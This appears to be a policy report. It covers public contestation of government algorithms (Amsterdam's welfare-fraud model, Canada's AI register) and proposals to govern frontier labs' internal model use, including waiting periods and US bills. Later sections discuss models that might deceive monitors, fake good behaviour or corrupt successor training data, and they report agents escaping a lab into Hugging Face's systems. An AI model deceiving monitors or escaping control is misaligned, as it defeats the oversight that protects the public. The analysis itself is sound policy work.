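*Slimme Check* (2024), from the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, summarises the council's objections. The council argued that variables such as year of birth made the model discriminatory. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a few irregularities, without enough transparency or democratic control. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3% and called the algorithm "disproportionate". At that rate, about 48 of the nearly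 1,600 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent, although the model also looked for honest mistakes.

The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. The Participation Council stopped engaging with the project.

The wider public learned of the model much later, in spring 2023, when the city added it to its Algorithm Register. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the data sources, describes the stages of human review and links to a data protection assessment. Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents that year, and the city immediately provided them.

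The elected city council could have stopped the project, but its members learned of it only in March 2023, years into development and in the month officials planned to start the pilot. The group that heard first could only give advice. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

### The bias tests and the pilot

The city tested its first model in May 2022 on applications from roughly the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. It made the same comparison for its caseworkers' wrongful flags, which few organisations do before introducing such a model. The results below come from the joint investigation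 and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the reporters' own analysis.

| Who did the screening | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, 2022 | Men (by 14%), people without Dutch citizenship (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
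| Retrained model, before the pilot | Men, but with almost no gap by nationality |
| Retrained model, in the 2023 pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

Whether the first model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants depended on how bias was measured. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, which suggests it was harder on non-Dutch applicants. But of the applicants it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, which makes it look harder on Dutch applicants. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, closing one of these gaps tends to widen another. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding who should bear the errors, and recipients could reasonably expect a say in that.

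To correct the bias against migrants, the developers changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Cases with serious errors counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. For cases without such errors, the developers did the reverse. This almost eliminated the gap by nationality but made the model less fair to full-time parents.

The pilot started in April according to the city, or in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and ran until the summer of 2023. People the model wrongly flagged could now be investigated. The model sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing the right ones. Lighthouse Reports suspects the 0.56 threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.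 A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. The reporters could not easily explain why the bias had reversed.

In Openresearch.amsterdam's more favourable account, the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there was no direct comparison. Privacy law also kept individual records from the reporters, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals. This let outsiders examine the model, but they had to trust the city's figures.

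The model's entry in the Algorithm Register does not give the pilot's results. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use, but still states there that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

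The recipients' objections changed the model, but the city continued with it for 20 months after receiving their advice. The test results had a more direct effect. Developers retrained the model because of the first result, and officials went ahead because of the next. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," said Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the model despite the recipients' opposition.

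The results alone did not settle the matter. De Koning's team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found a biased pilot very difficult to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Earlier that November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had formally recommended ending the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes growing political pressure. The objections probably made it harder to continue after a bad result, though the record does not show how much weight the Participation Council's advice carried by then.

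The city stopped because of bias, so it never had to answer the complaint that scoring every applicant to find a small number of problems was disproportionate. That complaint would have applied to an unbiased model too. Stopping also returned the work to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

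### What Canada's register contains and omits

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced the register on November 28, 2025. The register covers 42 institutions and leaves out AI in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. The government wanted to inform the public and help departments avoid duplicating one another's work.

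In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in Canada's AI register. They counted the answers in standard fields, then coded the descriptions for what they revealed about data and predictions, office procedures and staff judgement. One researcher did the first coding and refined it with the other three, so the conclusions depend partly on interpretation. They did not test the systems or ask affected people how they had used the register.

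An entry typically includes the system's name, developer, responsible institution, purpose, status, data sources and expected results. Government employees are the intended users of about 86% of the systems. About 21% of the systems use personal information, and 24% of entries do not specify what data the system uses. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system, and many do not mention that it can make mistakes.

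For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. A traveller stopped after a match could learn from the register that the tool exists. But the entry contains almost nothing about how officers check a match, so the traveller could not tell whether officers treated it as a hint or as an automatic reason for a search.

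The register also does not name Chinook, which the immigration department uses to process visa, study permit and work permit applications. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government had left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, an applicant who has read about Chinook in the news will not find it by searching the register for that name.

Das and colleagues conclude that such a register risks offering "visibility without contestability". A government that publishes partial information about hundreds of systems can look accountable even when a person harmed by one of them still does not know who made the decision or how to challenge it.

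This criticism is fair, but the register is an early draft. According to the Government of Canada, officials assembled it from existing sources, including answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. According to the government's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, they consulted the public from January to March 2026. A second version is due by the end of the year, and in the plan the government promises information on training, bias and measures of success. Many entries also describe office tools for translating or summarising documents, which have little need for individual appeals processes.

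In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggests that the register also include links to impact assessments, an explanation of where humans oversee each system, and data on performance, including complaints. The links will help only where assessments have been published, and Das and colleagues cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available assessment.

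### Whether disclosure is enough

Amsterdam met only some of the conditions for contesting a decision. It gave recipients' representatives early notice and enough detail to object to specific variables. Officials met with them and answered questions, but did not have to follow their advice. The alderman and the elected council could end the project, but did so only after the pilot had produced its own evidence.

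Canada's register could give early notice of some systems, since 44% of the systems it lists are still in development. But it has no field for when an institution will decide whether to use a system, or for how people can object before then. For the 39% already in production, notice has come too late for people to influence the original decision.

A register may attract few visitors. In 2023 the Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that its national algorithm register had about 400 visitors a week. That figure excludes Amsterdam's own register and does not show how many visitors were affected by a listed system. Journalists and advocates can still use a register on other people's behalf, as Lighthouse Reports did with Amsterdam's documents.

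Voluntary disclosure by vendors has similar weaknesses. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 fact sheets that AI vendors had completed for American state and local governments, and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Vendors often treated the fact sheets as marketing and left out details of how they had designed and evaluated their systems, partly for fear of lawsuits and competitors. But the fact sheets helped officials start talking with vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend following up the fact sheets with questions, tests or outside evaluation.

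*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes and provides the broadest evidence on what makes a challenge succeed. Challenges succeeded fastest when the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular institution, and that institution had an easy alternative. In 2020, for instance, British students got rid of an exam-grading algorithm within the year. When the harm was anticipated and the demand threatened an institution's central interests, publicity and a strong coalition were not enough, as with the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The sample consists of well-documented public disputes, so it cannot show how often challenges succeed overall.

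One of the 43 disputes suggests that a right to be heard can matter more than knowing how a system works. Idaho refused to reveal the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets, calling it a trade secret. The claimants argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement for the formula. The state had still not fully introduced the replacement when Pi and colleagues wrote, fourteen years into the dispute.

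### What frontier developers could copy

Early notice is the easiest of these practices for AI developers to adopt. A developer could describe a model's expected abilities and intended uses while still training it. Amsterdam's experience suggests telling the people who can stop a project about it at the same time as the people it will affect.

A standing body of affected people could also advise the developer. For a model with strong hacking abilities, it might include hospitals, small software projects and local governments. Its members would need time to learn how the model works, as the Participation Council had, and the developer should have to answer their advice in writing. They would also need a way to take unresolved objections to a regulator. Otherwise, the developer could accept the easy suggestions and ignore the rest, much as Amsterdam did. A right of appeal after deployment is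 a poor substitute. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on welfare AI, in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

Developers could also copy Amsterdam's pilot, with the conditions for stopping agreed in advance. Amsterdam asked whether the model was unbiased and better than caseworkers, and the live results contradicted the encouraging earlier tests. A frontier developer could begin with a small group of users and commit to withdrawing the model if, for example, it took more than a stated number of unauthorised actions. The pilot and its stopping conditions would have to start with internal use. A small pilot would still protect people only from harms that the developer can stop in time, which excludes those from stolen weights.

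Other features of the Amsterdam case do not apply to general-purpose models. The city knew whom its model would affect. About 35,000 residents were on welfare at the end of 2024, and associations already represented them. Nobody can list everyone a general-purpose model will affect, so any panel would leave out some people the model later harms.

An elected official, Groot Wassink, was also responsible for Amsterdam's model and had to defend the project before councillors from rival parties. A developer's chief executive, by contrast, answers mainly to a board and investors.

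Finally, Smart Check did one narrow job, so investigators could check whether each flagged application deserved attention, and the city could calculate an error rate for each group. A frontier model does thousands of jobs, and no single error rate describes them all. Amsterdam could also go back to its caseworkers when the model failed, whereas a frontier developer that stops a deployment may give up its main product.

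## The proposal to release a model before using it to build the next one

A frontier developer can also stop releasing its newest models but keep using them internally. More than two dozen people familiar with the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for an Axios report published on November 24, 2026. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep the best models inside the company and sell products for particular fields, such as science, instead of general access.

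The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are. But Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for how it used models itself. METR had made a similar argument in January 2025. This leaves open what a company should do with a model it considers too dangerous to release. The most worrying possibility is that the company will use it to build a stronger one.

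### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed several principles for federal legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He did not think models could yet build their successors without human help, but thought they might be able to soon.

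Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment that it may extend. The Straits Times saw the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with investors' demands. Amodei defended it by saying that even a short delay stops a new model from being used immediately to build the next generation.

Critics replied that 14 days would hardly matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, which would mean 84 days of waiting in total. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months.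 The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but the effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

A company could follow any of these waiting periods without telling the public that the new model exists. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Under both policies, Anthropic's researchers could start using a new model after two weeks while the public waited indefinitely.

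### Patel's amendment

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on December 2, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports a waiting period but adds that the public should have the model during it. Under his proposed industry-wide rule, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days.

The proposal would let a developer keep some models unreleased, and take time after training the others to build safeguards against biological and computer attacks. The public version of a model could even refuse to help with frontier AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

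A week earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* had suggested a simpler rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research, with no waiting period after release. Brinton did not expect the rule to slow AI development enough by itself, but thought it was clear and would not badly damage the companies' revenue.

Patel mainly argues that a company should not trust a model with its most dangerous job, building the next model, if it does not trust the model with the public. He compares doing so to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and then leaving it at home with a baby. He thinks a company that has made a model safe enough to build its successor must already have solved the problems that prevent release. If the company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they may also miss a group of agents corrupting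 the next model's training data.

This argument is convincing if the company fears that the model will deceive its monitors or pursue goals of its own. Such a model can do more damage with access to the company's training code than as a customer's assistant. The argument is less convincing for misuse, because a model that obediently finds software flaws is much more dangerous when used by a criminal than by a vetted engineer. Public filters have to stop misuse among millions of strangers, whereas a company can limit how many staff use a model and record everything they do. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of what attackers might do with it, so it could consistently consider the model too dangerous to sell but safe enough to use internally.

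### The case against delaying release alone

The AI Futures Project had already questioned the practice of testing a finished model and withholding it until it passes. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay it published about four months after Mythos went into internal use, describes a cycle in which a company uses one model internally to develop a more capable one, releases that second model, and then uses it internally to develop a third. A model able to seize power might do so only after its release. But its goals would depend on the earlier model that did the research, so safety checks at release could come too late. By then the new model might be able to fake good behaviour, and the company would face competitive pressure to release it.

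The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It goes further in a footnote, saying that the company should publicly release a model that is nearly able to automate AI research before using it for that research. Patel later proposed essentially the same order.

The obvious objection is that early release could enable misuse. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says that the effect over one to five years is unclear and that delay is likely to be harmful in the long term. Gradual releases show people what the models can do and give more defenders access to them. If a company holds back several models and then releases a much stronger one, society has to adapt to all the progress at once.

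The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But a model can meet that standard and still enable serious harm. A criminal could use an unpatched flaw to shut down a hospital, for example, and almost none of the flaws Mythos had found were fixed when Anthropic announced it. The argument for early release is stronger for a model with good filters, like Fable, than for Mythos Preview in February.

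### Applying the rules to Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and Fable 5 went on sale on June 9. The proposed rules differ widely on when the company would have been allowed to start using Mythos Preview for AI research.

| Rule | Start of the wait | First day of research use |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, as happened | None | February 24 |
| Anthropic's 14 days | February 24 | March 10 |
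| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | February 24 | April 25 to May 25 |
| Brinton's release rule | None after release | June 9 |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | June 9 | September 7 |

Patel's rule would have delayed research use by 195 days, more than twice the longest wait Amodei recommended. The calculation assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview on February 24 and immediately used it for research. But staff received an early version that day, so the waits in the second and third rows might have started later.

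It also assumes that Fable 5 counts as the public version of Mythos Preview, although Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the later Mythos 5. In a June evaluation on 38 difficult software tasks, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the release of the stronger model as permitting research use of the weaker one. If the rule required the release of the same model, Anthropic could not have used Mythos Preview for research while keeping it off general sale.

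The government's shutdown of Fable from June 12 to July 1 complicates the count. Research use could have begun on September 26 if the count had paused for those 19 days, or on September 29 if it had restarted when access returned. The law would need to specify which rule applies, since a government order or a technical failure could otherwise determine when a company's research resumes.

The least realistic assumption is that Anthropic would have launched Fable on the same day under Patel's rule. Every day without a release would also delay the company's research, so it would have a strong reason to launch sooner. A release on April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos, would have allowed research use from July 6, two months earlier than in the table. This pressure could be useful if a company was holding back a safe model for commercial reasons, but it could also lead a company to launch before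 its filters were ready. Safety staff would be under even more pressure than before an ordinary launch, and someone outside the company would need the power to refuse a release that was not ready.

For later models, the rule would affect Anthropic's current plans. METR (2026) had assessed Mythos 5.2 by September 23, nearly seven weeks before its release on November 9. Ninety days of public use would end on February 7, 2027. Anthropic intends to start training its next generation of models in January, so under the rule it would have to start without help from Mythos 5.2.

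### How far the public is behind

Brinton estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from a chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The chart shows models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. For each day from late February to late September, Brinton compared the capabilities available inside the company with those available to the public. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Fable was unavailable.

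Anthropic put its earlier rate of progress at about 13.6 points a year on this index, so a 5-point gap would represent a little over four months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a recent rate about 1.9 times the earlier one, which would reduce the same gap to a little over two months. As progress accelerates, a delay of a fixed length leaves the public further behind in capability.

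Brinton's estimate is good evidence that a substantial gap existed, but weak evidence of how large the gap is across the industry. It covers one company over seven months, and it starts with Mythos Preview, an unusually large advance. Anthropic's index relies mostly on the company's internal benchmarks, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, so outsiders cannot compare its scores directly with Epoch's public ones. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, which leaves out any earlier use by a small research team. A single score also doesn't measure how much safeguards limit a public model.

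Patel expects the gap to grow because releasing a model will become more expensive and less rewarding. A company has to build filters and interfaces, make secure arrangements with cloud providers, and train the model for tasks that do not help its own research, such as designing slides. Patel also thinks AI could start to automate some white-collar jobs end to end within a year or two. If each new model threatens another group of workers, companies may fear that a release will provoke public anger or government action that they could avoid by continuing their research in private.

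The government's order against Fable gives them some reason to think so. But the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so using a model privately does not guarantee that the government won't intervene.

Sales to the public may become less important too. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. In the letter, the fund estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's figures. But Anthropic still has good reason to sell strong models, because it became a listed company in November and its shareholders will want revenue.

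### What outside testing could find

The first benefit Patel expects is faster progress on alignment. A released model has far more testers than a company can hire, and they find problems the company missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable. If a developer had to wait 90 days before using the model to build anything else, it could fix such problems first.

But 90 days without incident would not prove that a model was safe to use for AI research. AdamYedidia mostly supports Patel's proposal but doubts that a trouble-free release would be such strong evidence. Customers rarely give a model access to a developer's training systems or ask it to run large experiments for weeks. A deceptive model could also behave well with customers and wait for an opportunity inside the company. And if the public version refused to help with frontier AI research, as Patel would allow, outsiders could not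 test it on the task the rule covers.

Internal use can also reveal problems, as it did with Mythos Preview. The AI Futures essay acknowledges this advantage but favors using a model in less dangerous settings before assigning it AI research. Patel's rule allows this because it restricts only using a model to build its successor. During the 90 days, staff could test the model in sealed environments or use it for routine work, and compare what they found with reports from the public.

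### Whether people need a release to take notice

Patel also expects releases to alert the public and governments to progress they might not notice if it stayed internal. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could believe that Mythos was a single jump and that AI was otherwise progressing at its old speed, but the unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

The AI Futures essay warns of a period of very fast progress that only the leading company and a few senior officials can see. The important decisions might already have been made by the time the public noticed. Limited access for selected partners would help a little, but the group thinks it misses most of the benefits of a full release. Glasswing's members learned from their own work what Mythos could do, while most other people had to rely on Anthropic's description.

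A company can attract attention without releasing a model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Mills cites both as public signs of how powerful the unreleased models are. Anyone with the necessary training can check a proof, and publishing one does not help criminals attack hospitals.

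Demonstrations have a different weakness, which is that the company chooses them. A proof shows what the model achieved on one occasion, but not how often it fails, how it behaves when it meets a restriction, or whether it can do people's jobs. An accountant may learn more about what is coming by trying a new model on last month's accounts than by reading about a theorem. For the most dangerous abilities, though, a demonstration by independent testers is clearly better than letting everyone try them.

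Published measurements can also change minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's November report on Anthropic led many readers to expect faster progress. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's contribution to the research. Customers could not have discovered this by using Claude, because it concerned how Anthropic worked as well as what its models could do.

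The report had gaps that a release does not have. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Reports can also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers of Anthropic's August report had to wait until November to learn that METR, which had private information, thought this.

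People therefore learn different things from releases and reports. They need to try a model or see fair tests of it to know whether AI can do a particular job, and they need figures from inside the company to know whether AI research is speeding up. Patel's rule would automatically provide the first kind of information, but a company could obey it and still say nothing about its research.

### Power and competition between developers

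The remaining benefits concern the balance between companies. If only one developer can use the best model, it can improve that model faster than anyone else and may gain enormous power. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said the company's Astra model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. According to his post in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), it raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. Patel's rule would have removed part of this advantage. Before release, OpenAI could still have used Astra to write ordinary products, but not to build its next model.

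Access to the same model would not give everyone equal power. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the companies also have far more computing power than the public to run their models. A small laboratory with Fable can run a few agents, while Anthropic can run huge numbers of them. Release would spread power most effectively among rivals that already have large data centres.

Those rivals might use the model to speed up their own research. They could also copy some of its abilities by training their models on its answers, a method called distillation. The AI Futures essay considers this acceleration plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since dangerous models would arrive sooner and the leader would have less room for caution. The essay still considers the benefits probably greater.

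Patel would respond by letting the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research. That would make it harder for a rival to benefit during the 90 days when the model's maker cannot use it for research. But it would also weaken the argument about competition, because the maker would regain a private advantage on the ninety-first day. If rivals could use the model for research, the maker would have less reason to race because they would share in the gains, but research across the industry might speed up. A legislature would have to choose which of these effects it wanted more. Neither Patel's rule nor Brinton's has been tried.

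### Preventing evasion

A company could technically comply with the rule by releasing a much weaker version. Filters that block a few dangerous subjects may be acceptable, but the public would learn little from a smaller model with the same name. A company could also set an extremely high price or allow each customer only a few questions a day. The law would need to require the same underlying model, list the permitted restrictions, and let an independent tester compare the released and internal versions. Rules on price and usage limits would be harder to write, because a large new model can be expensive to run.

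Developers also change models continually. Researchers might never be able to use a current version if every small update restarted the 90 days, but if no update did, a company could release one version and then improve it greatly in private. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait without any public release, and its rule might solve this problem. The wait would apply once a version was substantially more capable than the last one to complete it.

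Under that proposal, a developer would file a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model's exact weights with an auditor. For a set period, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as when the company needs a repaired model to stop a harmful one. Banning almost all internal use would be easier to police than Patel's ban on building a successor, because the same coding agent may work on both products and training software. But the public would learn nothing unless the auditor published the filing.

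A release date is easier to verify than a ban on private research. To check compliance with Patel's rule, an auditor would still have to inspect computer logs and know about every model the company had trained, because a developer could avoid both the wait and the release by concealing a model. The rule therefore cannot replace inspection inside the company, although a public launch would give inspectors a model to compare with what they found there.

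An American law would not bind developers in China. They could use a released American model for their own AI research while its maker waited to do the same, unless the model reliably refused to help them. Brinton believes that the United States could keep its lead under his rule, which is less demanding than Patel's. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, an international agreement is probably necessary. A domestic rule could still slow the competition between American companies, which Amodei describes as rarely more than a few months apart. But Congress would be under pressure to suspend the rule if a Chinese developer began to catch up.

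## US federal proposals and outside evaluators: telling the government instead of the public

A limit on internal use, such as a waiting period before a model may help build its successor, works only if someone outside the company knows the model exists. The main proposals before Congress in December 2026 would give most of that information to federal officials and to evaluators who work largely in confidence, while the public would get less of it, and often later.

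### Who would learn of a decision, and when

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI to choose from, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and one Republican, is still a discussion draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation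 (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a separate framework on the use of AI to develop new models.

| Proposal | What would trigger disclosure | Who would learn first |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Release of a new or substantially changed model | The public, or Commerce if the release is confidential for security reasons |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Internal use, usually every three months | Commerce |
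| FRONTIER Act, July text | A critical safety incident | Commerce, within 72 hours |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | The regulator, which must approve it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned internal use or release | Government evaluators inside the company |
| ARI framework | Use of AI to develop new models | The federal government |

Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the public would get most of its information when a model is released. The developer would have to publish the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of its risk assessments. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to justify the redactions and send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This goes further than California's SB 53, because an official could check whether the redacted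 information was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

The proposal makes an exception for releases that are confidential for security reasons. The developer would send its report to Commerce by the time the chosen customers got the model, and could delay publication until it first deployed the model without confidentiality obligations. If this rule had applied to Mythos Preview, and the early partners' access had counted as a confidential deployment, Commerce would have had the report weeks before Anthropic's announcement in April. But if a model only ever goes to selected partners under confidentiality obligations, the developer might never have to publish a report on it.

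Developers would not have to file a report when they start using a model internally, because the July text, like SB 53, excludes internal use from its definition of deployment. Large developers would instead send Commerce regular summaries of the risks. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent billions but had no revenue would therefore be exempt, as it is in California. The provision for updating these thresholds lets Commerce raise them by regulation but not lower them.

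The rule on incidents is a bigger change. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. Losing control of a model would be enough. The 72-hour reporting period would start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, so executives' failure to connect the evidence would not easily give a company more time. If what OpenAI's security staff found on July 5 amounted to loss of control, the report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face would not necessarily have heard about it, because the report would have gone confidentially to Commerce and any state attorneys general who had signed up to receive such reports.

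The July text would also require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to assess whether it had followed its own safety framework, and would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough, including for internal use. The organisation would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any important limits on what it could examine. The investigators from METR and Redwood described such limits voluntarily after the Hugging Face intrusion.

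The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before a release, so officials would hear of it while they could still prevent it. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this arrangement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. However, a formal refusal would give a developer a decision to challenge, which OpenAI's customers did not have when the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6. How much everyone else could do would depend on whether the regulator had to publish applications and the reasons for its decisions. American law lets people request a hearing on a proposed nuclear reactor's licence if the reactor may affect their interests, and Congress could provide a similar right for AI releases.

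The SAFE AI Act would inform officials earliest. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators inside each company would test models before both internal and external deployment. Under that rule, federal staff would have known about Mythos Preview before February 24, when Anthropic's employees began using it. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and CAISI, the department's testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research. Most of these measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, but the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

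The sponsors have said less about what the public would see. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and "increased transparency". The draft's liability rule may be its most useful provision for affected groups. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The volunteer who cleaned up the German wiki might have had a claim under such a rule, but only after learning whose agents were responsible.

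ARI's framework starts with what companies do internally. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. It could therefore reveal a gradual change that no launch or accident would. But if officials did not publish the figures, those figures would not serve as the kind of public indicator that Kingdon thought could put an issue on the agenda.

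### Where outsiders could object

The July FRONTIER text would let the public comment on the rules, but none of its duties gives an affected group a say in whether a particular model goes into use. Commerce would have to publish proposed regulations and consider comments on them, as in ordinary federal rulemaking. A hospital association, for example, could comment on what a safety framework must contain, which changes to a model require a new report, or how fully a company must justify its redactions.

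After that, outsiders would depend on officials to act. Anyone could report an incident confidentially, but Commerce would not have to review reports from the public. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, but only the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could sue for them. One advantage over California's arrangement is that if one attorney general declined to act on a complaint, the person who made it could try another.

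People have had more influence over the bill's wording. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, objected. Rep. Trahan's office says the sponsors narrowed the override in response and the group now supports the bill. The sponsors consulted on the rewrite for seven weeks, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases.

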